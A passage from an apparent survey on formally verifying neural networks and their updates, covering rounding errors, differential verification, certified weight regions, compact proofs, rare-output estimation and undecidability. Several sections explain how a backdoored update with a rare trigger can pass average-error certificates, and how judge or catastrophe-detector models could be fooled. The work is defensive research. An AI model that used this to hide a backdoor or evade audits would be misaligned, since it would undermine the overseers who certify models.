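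Making a network verifiable still lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained with intervals. One classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% keep the correct label when every pixel changes by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classifies only about 57% of unmodified images correctly, and 35.5% provably keep the correct label.

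A wider network trained for changes of 2/255 is more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier proved only 60.3% of its images safe. The wider network could still be the more robust of the two, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. The share of images that are safe is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower one. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the timeouts for all six networks add up to about 35 days of computing.

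### From exact arithmetic to running code

Most of these proofs concern a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round. Manino and colleagues give a simple example, the activation function SoftSign, which divides x by |x| + 1. A larger input never gives a smaller output in exact arithmetic, but it can in 32-bit arithmetic, where an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. The computer rounds the denominator up enough to lower the quotient.

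Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network but unsound for the program that runs. Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but they still bound the network's exact output, which differs slightly from what the deployed program computes.

Rounding may seldom matter for networks that nobody designed to exploit it. Manino and colleagues translated networks from an earlier VNN-COMP into C code and checked the counterexamples that verifiers had found to 208 claims. The code still violated 206 of the claims. This is only indirect evidence about proofs, because rounding can invalidate proofs of other claims even when it leaves these counterexamples intact.

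Rounding also complicates scoring in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a specification only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same claim could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers reran every counterexample with a fixed version of the software. If the output violated the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

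An auditor could instead verify the code itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 weights. They knew the right answer for each program or had good evidence for it. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and incorrect ones on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest.

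CBMC had the most correct verdicts, 371, but also 121 incorrect ones, all false alarms. PeSCo declared ten unsafe programs safe, which is a more dangerous mistake. ESBMC did best among the tools without errors, with 162 correct verdicts. Its 2025 version reached 231 but made ten mistakes, and the 2026 version made none but solved only 114.

The verifiers solved an average of 42% of the problems about single layers, but only 3% of those about whole networks trained for control tasks and none of those about a set of whole networks that estimate probabilities. These networks came from VNN-COMP and have at most a few hundred units, so verifying exact code remains far behind verifying the idealised network.

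A verifier could narrow the gap without analysing every operation. It could calculate the largest rounding error that any order of additions might cause and certify a network only if the proof holds by a margin larger than that error, though it would then return "unknown" more often. Developers could also deploy networks in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with the same number of digits after the point. Szász and colleagues note that the rounding error then has a known bound, which makes sound verification of the deployed network possible.

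## Proving that an update preserved a behaviour

A verifier for single networks has to analyse an updated model from scratch, against a specification that somebody must write. An auditor who already trusts the old model can use it as the specification, and then has to prove that the new model behaves like the old one on every input in a region D. Fine-tuning and compression often change the weights only slightly, and a proof can use the similarity between the two versions.

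### Bounding the difference directly

Consider the earlier two-unit network f and an update that raises one of its weights from 1 to 1.1:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

f′(x) = ReLU(x) − 1.1 · ReLU(x − 1), for x between −1 and 2.

Plain intervals put f in [−1, 2] and f′ in [−1.1, 2]. Subtracting one range from the other puts f′ − f in [−3.1, 3], which is too wide to show that the update was small. Even perfect bounds on each network would give only [−1, 1], because both have a true range of [0, 1]. Subtracting ranges allows f and f′ to take their values at different inputs.

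If we subtract the formulas first, the ReLU(x) terms cancel and f′(x) − f(x) = −0.1 · ReLU(x − 1), whose exact range is [−0.1, 0].

Differential verification does this subtraction layer by layer. Suppose a layer receives the values y in the old network and y′ in the new one, and multiplies them by W and W′. Then

W′y′ − Wy = W′(y′ − y) + (W′ − W)y.

The first term is the difference carried forward from earlier layers, and the second is the effect of this layer's weight change. The norm-based bound on the output change uses the same two terms but replaces every matrix with its largest stretching factor. A differential verifier keeps the actual weights and the range of each unit's values. In the example, the first layer did not change, so y′ − y is zero, and the second layer contributes −0.1 times a value in [0, 1].

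ReLU is harder to handle. Suppose a unit's input is z in the old network and z + d in the new one. The outputs also differ by d if both inputs are positive throughout the region, and they are equal if both inputs are negative. Otherwise the output difference lies between 0 and d. For example, if the update also changed the first unit's input from x to 1.1x, then d = 0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.2]. A simple verifier would keep that range after the ReLU, although the true range is [0, 0.2]. Later layers can enlarge this error, so the tools differ mainly in how tightly they bound this step.

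### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

ReluDiff introduced the method in 2020. When a unit might be active or inactive, ReluDiff bounds the difference by two fixed numbers and loses track of how it depends on the input. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, kept more of that dependence by using sloping bounds. They also gave some hidden differences their own symbols, so that errors could partly cancel in later layers. They illustrate the gain on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units, whose second version has weights rounded to whole numbers:

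| Method | Bounds on the change in output |
|---|---|
| Bounding each network separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff | −1.65 to 1.18 |

The NeuroDiff experiments covered 49 networks, each compared with a copy whose weights were rounded from 32 bits to 16. The largest, a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, has about 4 million weights. In one test on this network, 24 randomly chosen pixels of an image could take any value, and each tool had 30 minutes to prove that the original and rounded networks' outputs would differ by less than 1. NeuroDiff succeeded for 99 of 100 images, while an improved version of ReluDiff succeeded for one. On many problems NeuroDiff was more than a thousand times faster.

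Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, found that NeuroDiff's code checks only one output score, usually the predicted label's. Their tool, VeryDiff, checks every score. It writes every value as a centre plus multiples of variables that range from −1 to 1, a representation called a zonotope. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between them. All three share variables, so terms that the networks have in common can cancel.

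Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on networks from which they or earlier researchers had removed units or weights, in some cases followed by further training. They also ran it without the difference zonotope, which shows how much the differential method itself contributes:

| Networks and claim | Problems | Proofs by VeryDiff | Without difference bounds | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
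| Aircraft, outputs within 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 149 | 121 |
| Digits, outputs within 1 | 701 | 352 | 23 | 175 |
| Digits after retraining, outputs within 1 | 3,200 | 484 | 106 | not tested |
| Digits after retraining, same label | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 | not tested |
| Particle physics, same label when confident | 1,600 | 77 | 73 | 18 |

The differential method helped most with the digit networks, which have 784 inputs. On the aircraft networks, which have five, VeryDiff could do nearly as well without it by splitting the input region into small pieces. VeryDiff's median speedup over α,β-CROWN on the aircraft problems was 15 times, but every tool ran on a single processor thread, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because people normally run it on GPUs. On the property that NeuroDiff checks, VeryDiff's median speedup over NeuroDiff was 43 times on the aircraft networks and 4.5 times on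 the digit networks.

The third row is closest to fine-tuning because training had changed the remaining weights. VeryDiff proved 484 of those claims and found counterexamples to 310, so about three quarters were still undecided after two minutes each.

### Which equivalence claims benefit

Differential verification is naturally suited to proving a limit on how far the outputs can move, because that is what the tool computes. But users of a classifier usually care about its label, and the table shows that difference bounds slightly reduced the number of proofs that two networks choose the same label.

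Let g be the old network's lead for label A over label B, and g′ the new network's lead. Suppose the verifier has proved that the two leads differ by at most d. To show that the update preserved the label, it must prove that g′ ≥ 0 whenever g ≥ 0. The difference bound guarantees only that g′ ≥ −d, so it can't settle inputs where g is between 0 and d. In that case, computing the bound only takes time away from splitting the input region.

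Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim. The new network must agree wherever the old one gives its label a confidence of at least c, where confidence means the probability that the softmax function computes from the scores. A confidence of c implies a lead of at least

ln(c / (1 − c)),

which is about 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. If the update changes the lead by less than 2.2, every label that the old network gave with 90% confidence survives. The claim can hold on large regions, whereas exact agreement almost always fails somewhere near a boundary between labels.

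Even this claim was usually false for the particle-physics networks, which were designed for the Large Hadron Collider. VeryDiff found real counterexamples to 1,427 of the 1,600 claims. It proved more than four times as many claims as α,β-CROWN, but most of that advantage came from parts of the tool other than difference bounds, since VeryDiff proved 73 claims without them. Difference bounds mainly saved time, making proofs up to 677 times faster at 99% confidence. For one network with two hidden layers of 20 units, VeryDiff proved agreement at 90% confidence in 300 seconds. Without difference bounds, it had covered 19% of the input region when it reached the ten-minute limit.

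The speedups also depend on how far the weights moved. On networks that classify rice grains, the median speedup could exceed 100 when the absolute weight differences were below 20, and it declined as they grew. Networks with four hidden layers benefited less than those with two. A small ΔW therefore makes it easier for an auditor to find a proof about behaviour, although it doesn't show that an update is safe.

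These proofs assume exact arithmetic. Teuber and colleagues note that no available equivalence verifier comes with a principled argument that its results still hold under rounding, and they excluded NeuroDiff's 16-bit comparisons for that reason. The update in those comparisons itself consists of rounding, so ignoring rounding in later calculations is hard to justify.

Researchers have since applied difference bounds to one network that receives two similar inputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, used them to prove that small input changes never turn one confident label into another, anywhere in the input space. Earlier tools for this property reached 15 ReLU units, while theirs handled a layer of 500 and a network with six layers of 50. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification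 of Neural Networks*, tightened such bounds by splitting on the sign of a difference d before a ReLU. On 817 problems, this worked better than splitting on whether a single unit is active. Their method can still fail to settle a true claim, because even when the sign of d is known, the difference after the ReLU can be anywhere between 0 and d. The same kind of split could also help when comparing two versions of a network.

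All these networks are far smaller than a language model. Equivalence checkers for large models exist, but they address a different problem. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) concerns one model implemented in different software frameworks. Checkers in this area can apply rewrite rules to the two computations until they match. That makes sense when both programs should compute the same function, but a fine-tuned model computes a different function from the original, so there is no match to find.

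### Proving that a whole region of weights is safe

Differential verification examines one update after it has happened. Another approach is to prove in advance that every setting of the weights within some region around the trusted weights is acceptable, and then accept any update that stays within that region.

Research on hardware faults had already produced proofs of this kind. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a network still classifies a given image correctly when every weight in a layer may shift by a limited amount. If only one layer is perturbed, its output for that image is linear in the shifts, so ModelStar can represent it exactly. It has to approximate when there are later ReLUs or a second perturbed layer.

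On a six-layer digit classifier with about 1.6 million weights, ModelStar verified 189 of 200 images when each first-layer weight could move by 0.03% of the layer's weight range (the distance between its smallest and largest weight). An earlier method by Weng and colleagues verified 52. Storing the same weights in 8 bits could move them by about 0.2% of the range, several times the 0.03% tolerance. The proof has to cover the worst combination of 800,000 simultaneous shifts, which no ordinary update would produce.

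Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for regions that leave room for learning. They call a connected region T of weight space a locally invariant domain if it contains the current weights θ and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

Here φ measures how badly the model with weights θ′ does on an input x whose correct answer is y, and E is the average over the distribution of x and y. In the experiments φ is classification error, so every model in T has an error rate of at most δ. The aim is to find the largest such region.

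Searching over regions of every shape is intractable, so they mostly use boxes, which give each weight its own interval. They also replace the average over the distribution with an average over N examples. Finally, they bound the error over the whole box by interval bound propagation, extended to uncertain weights. If a layer's weights have radii R around their centres W, and its inputs have centres μ and radii r, the output radii grow from |W|r to

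|W|r + R|μ| + Rr.

The resulting error bound is never too low, so any box that passes is safe. Because the bound can be too high, a larger safe box may exist.

To find a large box, the algorithm works with the quantity

size of T + λ · (δ − error bound).

The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the ends of the intervals to increase this quantity, and raises the penalty λ when the error bound exceeds δ. Accuracy changes only when a predicted label flips, so it gives the optimiser no gradient, and the algorithm uses the probability of the correct label instead. Once the box is final, the algorithm computes its certificate from the actual accuracy.

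For example, suppose a network computes v · ReLU(x) − w · ReLU(x − 1), with v = w = 1, and its output at x = 2 must be at least 0.5, so 2v − w ≥ 0.5. The box with v ≥ 0.9 and w ≤ 1.3 is safe, and so is the box with v ≥ 0.8 and w ≤ 1.1. If further training ends at v = 0.85 and w = 1.25, the output is only 0.45. The developer can then project the weights into either box by moving each one to the nearest value its interval allows. Projecting into the first box raises v to 0.9, which gives an output of 0.55, and projecting into the second lowers w to 1.1, which gives 0.6.

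Neither box contains the other, so a developer can keep several and choose whichever interferes least with the new task. Boxes also exclude some good updates. For example, v = 1.5 and w = 2 give an output of 1, but both boxes would require a smaller w.

An auditor can check an update against a published box just by comparing each new weight with its interval, without knowing who trained the update, on what data or with what method. This is as easy as checking a limit on norm or rank, but an update inside the box is also guaranteed to meet the error limit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that such certificates could suit medical devices, because US regulators allow pre-planned model updates if the developer can show in advance that they are safe.

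### The finite-sample guarantee and the experiments

The certificate has to allow for an unrepresentative sample of examples. For an error between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − β, the true average exceeds the sample average by no more than

√(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

With 10,000 examples and β = 0.01, this margin is about 1.5 percentage points. The algorithm computes the worst error on each example over the box before averaging, so applying the inequality once can cover every update in the box.

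The inequality assumes that the box was chosen without using the examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out examples, but their pseudocode computes the box from the same data that trained the model. An auditor should therefore recompute the error bound on fresh examples, which takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model on them once.

The first experiments split the MNIST digits into five pairs and trained a small convolutional network on one pair after another. Updates confined to the boxes were competitive with standard methods for preventing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. But a safe box can leave the network little room to learn. In the hardest setting, where the network must distinguish all the digits seen so far, an ordinary box allowed an average accuracy of only 20% on the second pair. Using some examples from that pair, the developers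 could freeze the 82.5% of weights that mattered least to it and look for more room to change the others. This raised the accuracy to 73%, though results varied widely between runs. Training on two pairs took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a ResNet18 image network was trained on the first pair of classes, then most of it was frozen and only the classifier on top was updated. When the task was always to tell animals from vehicles, the method was consistently more accurate than the standard methods, but its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy they achieved in practice. Learning to distinguish a growing set of classes remained very difficult for every method.

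The language experiments also left the large models unchanged. Five commercial and open models turned each text into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained one linear layer to detect hate speech from them. They computed a box that protected balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, on the original dataset of online comments. They then updated the layer on five other datasets. The certificates guaranteed a non-trivial accuracy on the original task, sometimes with slightly worse performance on the new one. A similar experiment adapted an English sentiment classifier to other languages, and several of the models did about as well as with a standard method that gives no guarantees.

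A single linear layer is the easiest case for interval bounds. Each output has its own weights, so the bound on each example is exact, and the only looseness comes from computing the worst-case weights separately for each example. In deeper networks, the looseness compounds from layer to layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the allowed weight ranges may then leave early layers almost no room to change. Their results show that a developer can certify updates to a small classifier on top of a language model, but not updates to the language model itself.

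### Why an average does not exclude a backdoor

The guarantee limits the average error over a data distribution, and rare inputs hardly affect that average. If a trigger phrase appears in one prompt in a billion, misbehaviour on every such prompt raises the error rate by at most one in a billion. The sampling margin of 1.5 percentage points is 15 million times larger. An update can therefore stay in the box, meet the error limit and still contain a working backdoor.

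The search for the largest box can even make this easier. Suppose the small example has an extra term u · ReLU(t), with u = 0, where the input t is 0 in all ordinary data and 1 when the trigger is present. Because u doesn't affect the measured error, its interval can grow without limit, and the algorithm favours larger intervals. An update that sets u to −100 is then inside the box and changes nothing on ordinary inputs, but it ruins the output whenever the trigger appears. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues observed a related tendency in their experiments, where the optimisation seemed to favour weights that contributed little to the model's output.

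A developer could replace the average with a requirement on every input in a region D. Interval arithmetic can handle ranges of weights and inputs together, but the bounds become looser, and D must contain the triggered inputs. Differential verification already covers every input in D. A proof that the old and new models' outputs stay within 0.05 of each other rules out any trigger in D that would move them further apart. A proof that covers only inputs on which the old model was confident places no limit on the new model's outputs for the remaining inputs, which can be almost all of them at a confidence threshold of 99.99999%.

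### Inheriting the old model's faults

An equivalence proof guarantees good behaviour only if the base model already behaves well. If the base model agrees with false suggestions after the phrase "Quartz ledger:", a proof that the update preserved its behaviour on those prompts shows that the backdoor is still there. Teuber and colleagues explicitly assume that the old network, including its confidence, is trustworthy. A locally invariant domain has a similar limitation. It must contain the base model, so the error limit δ cannot be lower than the base model's error rate.

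Small permitted changes can also add up. Ten updates that each move an output by at most 0.1 can together move it by 1. Agreement on confident labels does not carry over from one update to the next either. The second version may choose the same label with less confidence, and the proof about the third version then does not cover that input. Auditors can avoid both problems by comparing each release with the original trusted model instead of its predecessor, which a fixed box does automatically.

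An update that repairs a fault must change the model's output on the inputs where the fault occurs, so the two versions can't be equivalent there. The auditor can instead divide the input region and prove a different claim on each part. In the first example, f and f′ agree exactly for x up to 1, and a verifier can prove that f′ stays between 0.9 and 1 for larger x. To divide the region this way, the auditor must know which inputs the repair should affect, but only the attacker knows this when the trigger is hidden.

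## Proofs about language models

The verifier α,β-CROWN has settled claims about an image classifier with 138 million weights, slightly more than the smallest version of the language model GPT-2 has. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the lack of comparable proofs about a language model's answers. Language models use attention, which is harder to bound than ReLU. Their inputs are sequences of tokens, and it isn't obvious what a small region around a sentence should contain. Most of the safety properties people want from them also have no agreed definition.

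### Attention and text

At each position in the text, an attention layer computes a score for that position and every earlier one. Each score is a product of numbers computed from two positions. The layer turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and returns a weighted average of values computed from those positions.

Interval arithmetic can give very loose bounds on attention because it treats the attention weights as independent, although they must sum to 1. Suppose a layer attends to two positions whose values are both 10, and each score is known only to lie between −1 and 1. The output is always 10, but each weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88, so interval arithmetic gives a range of 2.4 to 17.6. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this problem with a representation that keeps the sum of the weights at exactly 1. They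 use it to certify claims about attention near one particular input, such as which positions receive the most weight.

A verifier can make a ReLU exactly linear by splitting it into cases, but a product of two uncertain numbers stays nonlinear however finely the verifier splits their ranges, so some error always passes to the next layer. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that bounds carried through a language model's layers often become too loose to be useful.

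They also propose a way to define a region around a sentence. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. For each word, they take the smallest convex set that contains the embeddings of the word and its synonyms. The region includes every combination of points from these sets. If a sentence has 20 words with four synonyms each, the region covers about 95 trillion sentences. As with the sentence boxes in the verification competition, a counterexample may not correspond to real text.

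Ladner and Althoff applied verification to single layers of GPT-2 and other models. They bounded the gap between a layer's values and the output of a simplified stand-in network that researchers use to interpret them. Retraining one stand-in reduced the proven bound by about 90%. But they built each layer's region from sampled paraphrases, because verifiers can't yet carry the original region through the whole model. The layer proofs can be joined only if each region contains everything the previous layer can produce, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the region was about five times too small. A robustness claim may also be false, since replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next token 21% of the time.

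### Writing the specification

One narrow property is that a model never outputs a certain password from its training data, for any prompt up to the maximum length. Under ordinary sampling, no model has this property, because the softmax function gives every token a positive probability. The auditor has to assume that the model always picks the highest-scoring token, or replace "never" with a limit on the password's probability, such as one in a trillion per answer.

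Even then, the claim probably fails for any useful model. A user who types the password and asks the model to repeat it will get it back. Excluding prompts that contain the password doesn't help much, since a user can supply it in two halves and ask the model to join them. The auditor wants to know whether the model reveals the password to someone who doesn't already have it, which is much harder to write as a formula.

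A developer could enforce the original claim with a filter that deletes the string from every answer. Wu and Hilton (2024) make a similar point about unwanted single tokens in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The filter is simple enough to verify, but it is part of the deployed system, and nobody can tell from the weights whether it is running.

Now consider a broad property, that the model never helps with a crime. One way to make this precise is to appoint another model as judge. Wu and Hilton suggest that "writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4, when shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its response with "YES". An auditor could similarly try to prove that

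J(x, M(x)) = "no" for every prompt x,

where M is the audited model and J is a judge that decides whether the answer helps with a crime.

This is a proper mathematical claim, but the verifier has to bound the behavior of two language models instead of one. The judge will also make mistakes. A single false alarm on any prompt makes the claim false, and a proof would not cover harmful answers that the judge misses. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, considers a similar "catastrophe detector" in *Competing with sampling* and warns that a model smarter than the detector could fool it.

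The judge also receives only text. The same instructions for opening a lock help a locksmith and a burglar, and the prompt may not show which one is asking. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept like harm must be incomplete. Other technologies have the same problem. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that DNA synthesis machines come with no formal guarantee that nobody can use them to make smallpox.

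### Compact proofs

For tasks that do have a clear specification, the remaining question is whether a proof can be short enough to carry out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of inputs.

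Each proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain computation C never overestimates accuracy:

C(weights) ≤ average accuracy, for any weights of this architecture.

The other part of the proof is a record of running C on a particular model. The general argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the amount of arithmetic C does. The simplest C runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and computes its exact accuracy. Checking every input becomes impractical with longer inputs or a larger vocabulary.

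Understanding the model makes a shorter computation possible. The researchers found that these transformers pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The order of the inputs hardly matters.

A proof can therefore skip most inputs. Take the sequence 10, 50, 20, 30. Whether a wrong answer beats the correct one, 50, depends on a sum with one term for each number in the sequence. Ignoring position, this sum is the average of the sums for 10, 50, 10, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30. If the model answers 50 on both of those, it must also answer 50 on the original. So the proof only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, assuming the worst order for each. There are at most 87,360 such combinations.

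This is called the cubic proof, because its cost grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Gross and colleagues also built 100 shorter ones that replace parts of the model with simpler approximations and assume the worst about the errors:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Shorter than cubic, with tighter handling of sums | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
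| Shorter than cubic, without it | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Crude approximation of the direct path | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. After that, small further reductions in computation lower the guaranteed accuracy a lot. The direct path, by which the last number affects the output without passing through attention, contributes almost nothing to the model's real performance. But using a crude worst-case bound on it, as in the last row, makes the guarantee useless.

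Errors also compound. The matrix that determines attention is a product of several others and is very close to rank 1, so approximating the whole product by a rank-1 matrix works well. But when the researchers approximated each factor separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. Larger networks have many more places where errors can compound this way.

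Compact proofs are useful for auditing updates because the general argument holds for any weights of the same architecture, so after an update the auditor only has to rerun C. If fine-tuning has changed the mechanism, the guaranteed accuracy will probably fall, but the guarantee remains valid. But like any guarantee about an average, it doesn't exclude a backdoor, since 95.3% accuracy leaves room for errors on nearly 800,000 inputs.

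### From toy models to GPT-2

In 2025 Wu and others applied the method to networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that they got a tighter bound for the same length of proof when they used a more detailed explanation of the network. People still had to write a proof by hand for each model and task, which the 2026 paper calls the key bottleneck.

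The paper proposes to address this by generating proofs from a crosscoder, a network trained to describe the values at many layers with one shared list of features. The proof bounds the crosscoder's error layer by layer, using much the same recursion as the norm-based bound on a weight update, and the bound grows the same way. On a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single feed-forward layer but not for the full model.

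In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) rebuilt a language model to make it easier to verify. He started with a GPT-2-sized network that had simpler attention and activation functions, and removed its normalisation layers, which divide by a quantity that depends on the input. He then replaced the attention heads he needed with short programs that choose positions by fixed rules, and retrained only how those programs read and write values.

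The result is a small circuit that decides whether a quotation should end with a single or double quotation mark. Somani proved that it makes the right choice on 1,280 listed prompts, and that small changes to its final internal values can't alter the choice. The checks took 67 seconds. Running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts would be enough to test the first claim, so the solver is mainly useful for the second, which covers infinitely many changes. For a similar task, choosing the right closing bracket, the extracted circuit was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads.

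Somani states that he verified a modified version of the model on a fixed list of prompts, not the original model. That could suit a developer willing to ship the modified version, but an auditor who receives a vendor's unmodified weights can't use the proof.

### Estimates in place of proofs

ARC funded the work on compact proofs and, drawing on it, argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to bound every interaction between parts of the network, including those that have no systematic effect. It is also very hard to prove that something lacks structure. For example, nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in π, although almost everyone expects it.

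ARC instead assumes that quantities are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and calculates a best estimate on that basis. For the transformers trained to find the largest number, its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

The main safety application is estimating the probability of outputs that are too rare to find by testing. Wu and Hilton tried this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose tokens that the models output on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs, while each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

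Quadratic Logit Decomposition estimates the probability that a model will output a target token. It records the model's final internal values on n ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial records. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token, so it can be positive even when no input that triggers the token has been found.

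In the experiments, the method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than methods that search for triggering inputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that search often fails on the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero, and that the independence assumption tends to make estimates too high because uncorrelated values can still be dependent. Their own method had less bias, but they suggest that an estimator that errs on the high side may be better for a cautious safety audit.

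These methods still run the model. ARC has produced estimates from the weights alone, a form of static reading. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the distribution of inputs and calculate approximate averages, variances and correlations for each layer in turn. For example, if a unit's input follows a standard bell curve, they can calculate without sampling that its average after ReLU is about 0.399. On random feed-forward networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of this method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They also did well on rare events.

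The accompanying theorem shows that, for a fixed number of layers, the method eventually beats sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. But the theorem assumes polynomial activation functions and random weights, and it bounds only the average error over all such networks, so it guarantees nothing about the one network an auditor has been given. ARC says in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that estimation for trained networks will need extra information about which structure to track. Progress on this may be slow, since ARC writes in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, that matching sampling on a 432-weight model would be a major research breakthrough.

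ARC hopes more broadly that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than its weights, that lets an algorithm do as well by deduction as by sampling. The explanation needn't make sense to a person. The claim is a conjecture, and ARC hasn't yet formally defined what counts as deduction.

Even if the programme succeeds, an estimate lacks the guarantee that makes a certificate valuable. *Competing with sampling* gives an example where a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with probability one in a million. Treating them as independent gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, far below anything sampling could detect. But if an attacker has trained the model so that one phrase causes all three, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Someone who discovers the connection can correct the estimate, but until then nothing in the calculation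 reveals the mistake, whereas a proof would have had to rule the connection out.

Ruling out backdoors also requires very precise probability estimates. The chance that four random tokens spell "Quartz ledger:" is nearly ten orders of magnitude smaller than the probability of the rarest outputs that Wu and Hilton tested.

### Turning weights into code

Another idea is to translate the network into a form that existing kinds of program analysis handle better. *Fine-tuning a coding model to bypass the difficulty of verifying attention layers* (Gélineau) proposes training a coding model that takes weights as input and writes an equivalent program. An analyser would then check the program for a safety property, such as that the model isn't hiding its abilities. The code wouldn't have to be readable, so Gélineau expects to be able to generate training examples automatically.

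So far Gélineau has demonstrated the verification step, but not the translation. His earlier demo trains a network to do its task while an algorithm examines the weights and tries to prove a safety property for all inputs. The demo doesn't support attention layers, so he wants to convert them to code. His proposal requests funding, from $5,000 for computing to $160,000 for a year of full-time work. The main risks he lists are that the translation may be too difficult even for powerful coding models and that the resulting code may be no easier to analyse.

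A proof about the code applies to the network only if the two behave identically, and proving that would still require reasoning about the attention layers. The developer could avoid this by deploying the code instead of the network, if the code performs well enough. In Somani's quotation-mark circuit, the closest existing example, programs replace the attention heads, but he chose those programs for one narrow task.

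### AI systems that write proofs

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of major theorems. They already help with verification too. For example, a team used a coding agent to build Vibecheck. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step.

We can only infer how much this will help with language models. It should make the general argument in a compact proof much easier to write. An AI system could study a new model, guess its mechanism and write a suitable argument, which would remove the bottleneck of writing proofs by hand. With checked proofs, auditors would also not have to trust a verifier that gives only a verdict.

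An AI system may find a better computation C, but not one shorter than the shortest that works. If a model has memorised a million unrelated facts, a proof that it recalls them all correctly probably has to check each one. Major theorems are different because mathematicians choose short statements and hope for proofs that exploit some common structure. Nobody designs a language model's weights to have that structure, though a developer could train for it, as some already do with image classifiers.

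Better provers don't supply the specification either. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that verification checks a program against a specification but offers little help in judging whether the specification captures what people meant. AI systems can draft specifications, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that their translations from ordinary language into formal statements usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning. A valid proof of the wrong statement could make an auditor more confident without improving safety.

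## What undecidability and complexity theorems rule out

Some limits on verification apply to every algorithm, so neither a better verifier nor an AI system that writes proofs can get around them. Several authors conclude from these limits that nobody will ever be able to certify an advanced AI system as safe. Whether that follows depends on what each theorem assumes about the system and the verifier.

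### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a decider D existed. We could then write a program G that takes the code of any program p and uses D to check whether p stops when given its own code as input. If D outputs "yes", G loops forever, and if D outputs "no", G stops. When G is given its own code, D's output is wrong either way, so D can't exist.

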